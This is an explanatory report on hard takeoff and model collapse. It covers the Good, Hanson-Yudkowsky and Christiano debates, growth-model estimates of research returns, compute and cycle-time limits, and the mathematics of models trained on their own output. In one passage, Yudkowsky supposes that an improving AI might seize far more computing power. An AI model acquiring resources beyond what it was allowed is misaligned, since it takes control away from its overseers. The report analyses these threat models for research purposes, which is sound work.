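# Hard takeoff and model collapse: what happens when AI systems write AI code and train on their own output

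## What hard takeoff and model collapse mean

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman artificial intelligence over months or less. Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality or diversity in AI models trained on the output of earlier models. Both ideas concern AI systems that help build their successors. In a hard takeoff, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, whereas in model collapse, mistakes carry over from each model to the next. If both ideas are right, model collapse might limit takeoff. Whether it does depends on what passes from one model to the next, which in turn depends on how developers build a model.

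### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute how probable each possible continuation of a text is. In pretraining, developers give it an enormous amount of text, mostly human writing from the web, books and code repositories. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data, regardless of whether the data are accurate or of good quality.

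Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a human rater, another model or a testing program scores them. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Because the model learns from scores instead of imitating a text, the result depends heavily on whether the scores are right.

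All of this runs on software that somebody has to write. Data pipelines collect text, throw out duplicates and junk, and cut the rest into tokens. Training code spreads the work over thousands of chips and contains the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters. Kernels are small routines that do the basic arithmetic on a chip, mainly multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). Before a big training run, researchers do many small experiments, each with its own scripts, to find out which ideas are worth the money.

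AI systems have been taking on parts of AI development for a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists a better optimiser from 2016, a more efficient way to multiply matrices from 2022, and, by 2026, AI-written code for new AI systems and AI-run experiments that improve a system step by step. Ord calls these minor examples of partial automation. The volume of AI-written code is no longer minor, however. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), Anthropic credits its Claude models with most of the code it merges.

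### Good's argument and the dispute over speed

The idea that such help might build on itself is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He wanted one built early, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on it.

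As Ord points out, the argument implicitly assumes that the step repeats, with one AI building a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research than its maker. Good gave no reason why the steps should be large or quick. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, that one manages a further 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine surpasses its designer, yet the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. The argument also begins with a machine that already beats everybody at everything, so it doesn't cover the mixed teams of people and AI systems that come before.

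In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast AI would improve on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the debate as a book. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected a sudden and local rise, which he nicknamed "FOOM". He meant that a single system would leave everything around it behind within weeks or hours.

His main reason was that an AI that redesigns itself changes the thing doing the improving, which had stayed nearly fixed in the past. Natural selection hardly changed while it shaped animals, and the human brain hardly changed while people built up science and technology. Yudkowsky thought that a loop of self-improvement would almost always either stall or accelerate far beyond a human pace. He considered stalling a real possibility. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions)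 that optimises its own code gets faster only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled. He thought it very unlikely that returns would diminish at exactly the rate needed to keep progress at a human pace, a middle course he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, added causes of a jump that don't require a loop. An AI that is improving slowly might rent or seize thousands of times more computing power, or it might come to understand AI theory as well as the researchers do. He also refused to put numbers on the trajectory, and a commenter asked how he could then call the gentle path unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that one can fail to predict an asteroid's course and still estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. The logic is fair, but the size of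 the region that corresponds to a gentle path depends on which laws of diminishing returns are plausible for AI research, and nobody had measured those in 2008.

Robin Hanson, an economist, replied with the example of Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very fast, but he expected the growth to be shared. After a second debate, he concluded in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky,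 Jun 2011* that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation that took it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

A retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, checked the two men's predictions and gave Hanson a modest lead. Yudkowsky had been right that hand-coded databases of facts were a dead end. Hanson had been right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread easily between projects. He had also put more weight on computing power, which drove much of the progress after 2012. The importance of computing power is evidence against a takeoff by a small project with little hardware. It is weaker evidence against one at a company that already owns a huge stock of chips, and it comes from years when people did nearly all of the research.

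In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds a highly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world. His test for a slow takeoff, given in full in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has two conditions. World output must double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year interval in which it doubles. According to the same essay, Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

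A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a doubling in one year means 100 per cent. The recent pace is around 3 per cent. Christiano uses "slow" to mean smooth, so the term includes a world that goes from unprecedented growth to growth five times faster within a few years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticises the term because far superhuman systems may arrive sooner if weaker ones speed up research early on.

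Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* instead measures takeoff by the calendar time between human-level AI and superintelligence, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains. If weaker systems had already doubled world output over several years, and one company's AI then went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's measure and fast by Bostrom's. This report's definition of "hard takeoff" also uses calendar time. It leaves open whether the advance happens in one project or across a whole industry, although the LessWrong entry *ai takeoff* and many others include "local" in the definition.

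### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The name for the loop, "recursive self-improvement", causes even more trouble. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, found it used for at least three different things. Some writers, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous growth. Two people may therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun while agreeing on every fact.

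The METR researchers stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead speak of "self-sustaining acceleration", which concerns how strong the feedback is. Ord keeps the old term and defines it as broadly as possible, including loops in which people still do almost all of the work and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. His definition is more convenient for weighing evidence, because we can say that the loop exists without prejudging where it leads. In this report, recursive self-improvement therefore means that AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. Self-sustaining acceleration means progress that keeps speeding up even with no growth in human labour or computing power, and showing that it is happening requires separate evidence.

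### Model collapse

Model collapse is usually compared to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a phrase around a circle and it comes out mangled. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* gives the example of a model that learns about cats from many descriptions, few of which mention hairless ones. The descriptions it then writes may mention even fewer, or none. A second model trained only on those has little or no evidence that hairless cats exist, and its output underrepresents them further when it is used to train a third. The rare cases, or tails of the distribution, disappear first. Later the common cases blur as well, and in an experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues the text eventually became nonsense. Each round of training a model, generating data and training the next model on that data is one training generation. Shumailov thought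 large companies' customers were unlikely to notice model collapse, because those companies watch their data closely. He worried more about people who build models on a small scale.

### Four routes from one model to the next

The whispering game has only one channel. AI development has four, and they carry quite different things.

One way a model's output can affect its successor is through code and algorithms. A model writes a faster kernel or finds a better optimiser, engineers adopt it, and the successor needs less computing time to train or becomes more capable on the same chips. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that discover algorithms, some of which are then used to develop AI. The successor runs this code or benefits from it without having to learn from its text, so a bug can slow or ruin a training run without teaching the next model to write bugs.

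Developers also make synthetic data on purpose, by having a model write explanations, dialogues or worked solutions and then training the same model or the next one on the output. Here the trained model does learn to imitate that text, including its errors and omissions. But the developers know which texts are synthetic, so they can discard the bad ones and keep human data in the mix.

A model can also shape its successor through its judgments, though this is less obvious. It may score another model's answers, with the scores serving as rewards in reinforcement learning, or decide which documents enter the training set. Its preferences can then influence the successor even if none of its own text appears in the data. The result depends on the basis for those judgments. An external check applies a rule that is independent of the model, such as whether a program passes its tests, while a self-check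 relies on the model's own opinion. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked such signals from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided view of its own work. They report that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. This pattern may not hold generally, because their classification was partly automated and most of the papers were only months old.

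Finally, people publish articles, forum answers and program code written by models, and developers collect this material when they crawl the web for training data. The next model learns to imitate it just as it imitates synthetic data made for training, but nobody has selected this material, and often nobody knows how much of it there is.

The case for a hard takeoff rests mainly on AI systems improving code and algorithms, and on judgments about which experiments to run and which results to trust. Model collapse is a claim about training data, whether developers generated it deliberately or collected it from the web. Judgment matters to both, because it can also keep errors out of the data or, if poor, reward them. Evidence that a model degrades when trained on its own prose is therefore not by itself evidence that AI systems can't write better kernels.

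These routes affect each other, though. If poor data made a successor worse at programming or at spotting a promising idea, its kernels and experiments would also be worse, so model collapse could stall a takeoff. AI systems that are good at research might also reduce the data problem by finding better filters or methods that learn more from existing human text. The evidence therefore has to show whether, under the conditions in which developers really train models, the loss from data grows large enough to cancel the gains from better code and algorithms. A smaller loss would not by itself make a hard takeoff likely. METR's researchers, who could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, list shortages of computing power and experiments, as well as data, among the things that might stop one early.

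## Growth models: when AI research speeds itself up

Good's argument left open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. Economists have long studied a similar question: how fast technology advances when new ideas become harder to find. Several researchers have borrowed a standard equation from that work to determine when AI research would keep speeding up without more people or more chips. The equation gives a clear threshold, but nobody has yet measured the relevant numbers well enough to tell which side of it AI research is on.

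### From Jones's equation to a threshold

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so A doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power.

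The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. In practice, two teams often try the same idea, and some steps have to wait for others. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta), which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed workforce, every doubling of A divides this rate by 2^β. Keeping the rate constant therefore requires more and more researchers, because L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. This could explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially.

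Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that they run on a fixed stock of chips, C. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. (This assumes that models become cheaper to run as they become cheaper to train.) Research labour is then L = C·A, and putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls, and if they are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. The condition for a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration from better algorithms alone, is therefore λ/β > 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, or r, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research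 effort doubles, assuming both grow steadily.

Here r always means λ/β, but Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but usually have different values, so Ord's r can't be compared directly with the estimates below.

Suppose λ = 0.6. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 0.5 this factor is 0.93, so the doublings get quicker, and five of them take about 4.4 times as long as the first. With β = 0.75 the factor is 1.11, so the doublings get slower, and five take about 6.2 times as long as the first. An observer who had seen only five doublings would find it hard to tell the two cases apart. But after twelve times the first doubling time, A has doubled about 23 times in the first case and about 8 times in the second.

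| β (with λ = 0.6) | r = λ/β | Ord's exponent | Each doubling time, relative to the last | Time for five doublings | Rise in A after 12 times the first doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 4.4 | about 12 million-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 4,096-fold |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 6.2 | about 270-fold |

A value of r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be very fast for a time. In the slowest row, if the first doubling took a month, efficiency would rise about 270-fold in a year, even though each doubling took longer than the last.

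This model also differs from Good's idea. Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers who never become more intelligent. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But he adds that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks that have no clear rule for scoring the results.

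### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their data come from human research, because r means the same thing whoever does the work. If the number of researchers in a field doubles and efficiency doubles more than once in the same period, r is above 1.

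Eth and Davidson most trust an estimate for image recognition from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a median of 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson got about 4 by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by roughly 7 per cent growth in programming jobs and degrees, but they distrust this figure.

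Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers by judgement. Training efficiency leaves out gains from fine-tuning and from scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. It also leaves out some new abilities. Accounting for each of these might double r, so their best guess for current research is about 1 to 4. But in all the historical data, researchers also had more computing power every year. They therefore lowered the guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a future in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

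That range extends above and below the threshold, and the measurements behind it are weak. Counting the researchers in one field leaves out ideas they took from other fields and treats good and poor researchers as equal. If research effort actually grew more slowly than the head count, r would be higher than estimated, and if it grew faster, r would be lower. The value of r also can't stay constant forever, because there must be a limit to what a given set of chips can do, and r has to reach zero there. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research.

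### How big and how fast

Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the whole process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold, while computing power stays constant from then on.

They expected this jump to make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. One source for that range was a survey of five researchers, who put the speed-up of overall AI progress at anything from twofold to twentyfold. After the jump, each doubling of software takes

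2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. Here p is λ multiplied by a second number, α, the weight of research labour relative to experimental compute, which is the computing power spent on trying out ideas. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, p is 0.3. The range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. As software improves, r falls in a straight line towards zero, which it reaches when software hits its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden placed that ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, partly by asking how much more efficiently than a human brain a machine could learn.

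Their simulations gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress means the gains from both software and computing power in one year at the recent pace. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They thought 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change of approach in AI.

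The initial jump in speed affects these results more than the acceleration that follows. At the median values, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, and r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress, and ten years requires twenty. If the initial speed-up stayed constant for a year, it would therefore have to be above 6 or 20 to exceed these amounts. Their distribution spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the speed-up between 2 and 32, which puts about 60 per cent of cases above 6 and about 17 per cent above 20. These percentages are almost the same as those from the full simulation, in which runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down.

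Acceleration matters much more over very short periods. The simulations gave a 41 per cent chance of three years' progress within four months, and a 12 per cent chance of ten years' progress in the same time. With a constant speed-up, those chances would be about 21 per cent and zero. The case for the sharpest kind of takeoff therefore depends on r, while the case for a few years' progress in one year depends mainly on how much 900 times more research labour would help on the first day.

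The 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates comes from the chosen range, because 58 per cent of a distribution spread evenly on a log scale from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, say that guesswork strongly influences the results, and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. They also count training data as part of software, so damage from bad data would appear in their model only as a lower r or a lower ceiling.

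### Can more researchers make up for fixed chips?

The most serious objection is that a million AI researchers may produce many ideas but must share the same chips to test them. If testing limits progress, extra thinking soon stops speeding it up.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on labour and experimental compute, and labour rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed. The combined research input rises about 240-fold if σ = 2, 30-fold if σ = 1, and just under twofold if σ = 0.5. In that last case, no amount of extra labour could raise it above twofold. Whenever σ is below 1 and useful experimental compute is fixed, the research input has a ceiling, so self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips has to end. But the ceiling can be high enough to allow a large jump before progress slows. At σ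 = 0.8, it is sixteenfold.

Davidson and Houlden assumed σ = 1, which means that labour can always compensate for missing compute, but only in part. The threshold then becomes αλ/β > 1, where α is labour's weight. Giving labour half the weight cuts r to half of λ/β. If the right weight were only a third, r would be a third of λ/β.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their result depended on how they counted compute. When they used the total amount available for research, they estimated σ above 1, meaning that labour and compute are substitutes. When they adjusted for the growing size of the most advanced models, which limits how many experiments near that size a company can run, the estimate fell below 1, meaning that they are complements. Data on four companies over a decade isn't enough to determine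 which way of counting is right.

The disagreement is about how big a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, then as algorithms improve, each model takes less compute to train and the same chips can run more experiments. The number of experiments then grows in step with the number of AI researchers, neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, and the threshold is again λ/β > 1 whatever the value of σ. But suppose researchers learn only from experiments close in size to the largest current model, and the company keeps using its efficiency gains to make that model more capable. Each experiment then continues to take up the same share of the chips, so the number of experiments never rises, and a low σ would stop the acceleration.

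Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that smaller experiments can often replace larger ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better researchers could also catch bugs before a run begins, choose more promising ideas, and stop an experiment as soon as the outcome is clear. Work on prompting and scaffolding needs little compute. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, drew on interviews in which researchers expected to work only 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

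These replies make a hard stop less likely, but they don't show that r stays above 1. OpenAI could extrapolate GPT-4's performance because it already had a working method. Finding out whether a new method will work at full scale is harder. Past progress may also have depended on growing hardware because each larger generation of chips let researchers look for good algorithms at a new scale, where the easy discoveries had not yet been made. If the hardware stayed fixed, researchers would run out of these easy discoveries.

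The size of the correction matters because the median is so close to the threshold. Davidson and Houlden started with Epoch's 1.4 and raised it to 4 for better capabilities and post-training methods. They then cut it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales to explore, and to 1.2 because easy discoveries would run out before the process began. In their equation, removing compute growth would halve r if compute had been growing as fast as the workforce, and would reduce it further if compute had been growing faster. They reduced it by only a quarter, arguing that the number of experiments at the largest scale hasn't risen much. Halving r would also have been reasonable. With the later steps unchanged, that would have lowered the median to about 0.8, which is below the threshold, and the chance of acceleration from 60 per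 cent to about 40.

### Loops through chips and the economy

The number and quality of chips won't stay fixed, because AI systems can help design better ones and a company with more revenue can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) therefore extends the growth model to a network of research fields in which progress in one helps progress in others, with further feedback loops through hardware and the wider economy.

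A simplified calculation shows why these loops matter even if each is weak. Let H be the computing power of each chip and N the number of chips, so that AI research labour is A·H·N. Suppose that AI systems research both algorithms and chips, and that 1 per cent more research labour eventually raises A by r_A per cent and H by r_H per cent. Both gains feed back into research labour, so they add up, and growth accelerates if r_A + r_H > 1. If r_A and r_H are both 0.6, neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but the two together could. The economic loop adds a third term, s, which is the percentage increase in the number of chips when 1 per cent more AI labour leads to extra output and investment. The condition then becomes r_A + r_H + s > 1.

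Historical returns to hardware research look high. Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson report this estimate but warn that it may be too generous. The spending also paid for laboratories and equipment, which AI labour can't simply replace, and better chips have to be manufactured and installed before they are of any use. Acceleration through hardware and investment is therefore more likely than acceleration through software alone, but slower. It could bring explosive growth over years or decades without a hard takeoff, which has to happen within months.

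### Why acceleration need not reach infinity

When r stays above 1, Jones's equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the example with β = 0.5, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field expects a real system to reach a singularity. The usual view is that the curve fits for a while and then stops fitting, as an exponential curve stops describing a population's growth when food runs out.

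Ord also shows that acceleration and a singularity are different things, although Jones's equation makes them look the same. Consider

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises forever, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. But A stays finite at every date. After n doublings, log A is roughly proportional to n, so the next doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The total time therefore grows roughly like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which has no upper limit. A grows as A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. If A rises from 10 to 100 in some period, it reaches 10,000 after a second period of the same length and 100 million after a third.

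Growth like this could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues, because ideas spread among them. Ord thinks this exact balance is unlikely, since duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily upset it. His stronger argument concerns the cycle time, which he calls generation time and which is the time it takes to get from one better AI to the next.

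Jones's equation is continuous, so a gain in efficiency helps research the instant it occurs. A real AI system has to be finished before it can help build the next one. If every cycle takes at least a week, at most 52 can happen in a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't reach infinity, however large each one is. Ord proves that a singularity requires cycle times to shrink so fast that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, and the total gain to have no upper bound. Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. If AI systems took over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and infinitely many would be finished within four years.

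A singularity here requires cycles to get shorter. If each new AI improves on the last by a larger factor but the cycle time stays the same, the doubling time still shrinks towards zero without a singularity. Davidson and Houlden's simulations count doublings rather than cycles, so this distinction doesn't appear in their main model.

### What limits the cycle time

The time a round of self-improvement takes varies widely with what is being improved. An AI can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds. Improving the pretraining of the next model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks an AI that keeps redesigning its scaffolding may get somewhat better, but he expects the fastest loops, like this one, to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

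The length of training runs is the most obvious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. Pretraining a leading model can take several months in a large data centre. Part of this delay is a choice, because developers train longer to get a better model. Eth and Davidson note that if algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. They argue that if each run were shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

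Davidson and Houlden tested this in a variant of their simulation. In a typical accelerating run, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. They added a sixth doubling, which the AI systems use entirely to halve the training time. This hardly changed the chance of more than three years' progress in one year, or the chance of more than ten. But the variant lets training times keep shrinking for as long as progress accelerates, whereas Ord thinks they would reach a minimum. Each step of training depends on the result of the previous one, so beyond some point extra chips no longer shorten training. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish and check that the new model works before they let it build the next.

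A takeoff could still be fast if the cycle time had a minimum. Suppose a cycle takes 13 weeks at first, improves AI by 10 per cent, and makes the next cycle 10 per cent shorter. AI initially improves at about 46 per cent a year. After a little over two years, the cycle time is down to a week. If it can't fall any further, growth stops accelerating and becomes exponential, but with 52 cycles a year, AI improves about 140-fold annually. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the cycles, become exponential but fast once the cycle time stops falling, and finally plateau as the possible improvements run out.

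Even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver ten years of ordinary progress every year. Whether progress is fast enough for a hard takeoff depends on how short the cycle becomes and how much each cycle adds before the plateau. A measured value of r is not enough to determine this, because it describes only the stretch of progress it was measured over, and returns may rise or fall later. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

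## Mathematics: why models trained on their own output degrade

Shorter development cycles would let AI systems improve faster. But if each model trains on text from the previous one, shorter cycles also mean more training generations per year, and each generation can lose information. Researchers have calculated how much, using models simple enough to solve exactly. When each model trains only on the previous model's output, the losses add up and nothing restores the missing information. The losses can stay small, or even shrink to nothing, if developers keep their old data, add new human data or check the model's output.

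### Three kinds of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, attribute the losses to finite samples, limits on what the model can represent, and imperfect training. They consider finite samples the main cause. By chance, some things appear too often in a finite sample, and others too rarely or not at all. This error shrinks as the sample grows.

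A limited model family causes errors even with unlimited data. If the data form two separate humps and the model can represent only one, it will fit a single wide hump over both and generate values in the gap, where the data had hardly any. On its own, this error would arise only once, because the next model could copy the single hump perfectly. Imperfect training is a separate source of error. The optimiser or the training objective may favour some solutions over others, so that a model fails to learn a pattern it could have represented.

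Errors compound because each model learns from its predecessor's mistakes as if they were real data. If a model gives high probability to something that never occurred, it will generate examples of it, and the next model will train on them. A more flexible model may represent the true pattern better, but it may also reproduce the noise more faithfully and pass it on. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when the model loses the tails, from late collapse, when its output hardly resembles the original data.

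### How a rare fact disappears

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see without the other two errors. Suppose a model is just a table of how often each fact appeared in its training data, and it writes new texts by picking facts at random in proportion to those frequencies. One fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts, and each generation has 1,000 texts.

On average, the fact will appear once in the first generation, but the number varies. Under the Poisson approximation, a standard formula for counts of rare events, the chance that it doesn't appear is 1/e, or about 0.37. It appears exactly once with the same probability, and more than once with probability 0.26. If it is missing, neither the next model nor any later one can produce it.

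If the fact appears several times, it vanishes later only if the line of copies descending from each appearance dies out. Averaging over the possible numbers of appearances gives

qₙ₊₁ = e^(qₙ − 1)

where qₙ is the probability that the fact has vanished by generation n, and q₀ = 0. The probability is about 0.37 after one generation, then 0.53, 0.63, 0.69 and 0.73 after five. After a hundred generations it is about 0.98.

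Across many repetitions, the fact's average frequency stays at 1 in 1,000. After five generations it survives in only 27 per cent of them, where it appears on average nearly four times as often as it should. A collection of 1,000 equally rare facts would therefore shrink to about 270. Eventually a single fact would fill all the data. Shumailov and colleagues prove that any distribution over separate items ends this way with probability 1, and that each item's chance of being the last one left equals its original frequency.

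Bigger samples delay the loss. With 10,000 texts per generation, the chance that the same fact vanishes in the first generation is about 1 in 22,000. That chance rises to 4 per cent within five generations and 82 per cent within a hundred. But a fact that appears once in 10,000 texts is now as likely to vanish as the first fact was with the smaller sample, so rarer facts remain at risk.

Unlike a table of frequencies, a real language model gives some probability to sentences it has never seen, and it can sometimes work out a missing fact from others. If the product of two particular numbers disappeared from the data, a model that had learned to multiply could still produce it, but it couldn't work out the missing founding date of a small village. The calculation therefore describes the loss of arbitrary facts better than the loss of skills.

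### How a bell curve narrows

The same thing happens to continuous quantities. For example, we can draw 100 values from a normal distribution, or bell curve, and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. We then draw 100 values from the new curve, discard the old ones, and repeat.

Maximum likelihood sets the variance to the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. This average is slightly smaller than the average squared distance from the true mean, because the values' own mean is the point that minimises it. With 100 values, the estimated variance is on average 99/100 of the true one. The expected variance therefore falls by 1 per cent per generation and halves in about 69 generations.

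A typical run loses more variance than this average. The variance rises by chance in some generations and falls in others, and because these changes multiply, a rise and a fall of the same percentage don't cancel. For example, a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the starting variance. After 69 generations, the median variance is about a quarter of the original, while a few runs with high variance keep the average at half.

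These chance fluctuations alone are enough to cause collapse. In their theorem on bell curves, Shumailov and colleagues correct the estimate so that the expected variance never changes, and prove that the actual variance still goes to zero with probability 1. They also prove that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the true distribution grows without limit. This growth comes from a small number of runs in which the variance becomes very large. In a typical run, the mean wanders for a while, then stops as the values become almost identical.

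The curve narrows more slowly when the sample is larger. With a million values per generation instead of 100, the expected variance would take about 693,000 generations to halve. Nobody will train that many generations of a large language model, so sampling noise alone is little threat to the common patterns in a big company's data.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a larger sample doesn't reduce them. Developers often set a language model to favour its more probable words, which makes the text more coherent but leaves out unusual continuations. In the bell-curve example, suppose each generation discards the values more than two standard deviations from the mean, about 5 per cent of the total. Even with unlimited samples, the variance then falls by 23 per cent per generation and halves within three generations.

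*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies how missing tails change scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. If synthetic text omits facts that make up 1 per cent of what the model will need, training on more of that text can't bring the error below 1 per cent. The loss goes unnoticed with a small dataset, because the model wouldn't yet have learned those rare facts from human text either. It shows up when the dataset grows and the model doesn't improve as expected. *A Tale of Tails* describes several versions of this, including scaling that stops, scaling that worsens with each generation, and models losing skills they had learned. Enough real data prevents the problem, and the amount needed depends on how much of the tail is missing.

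### What changes when developers keep the old data

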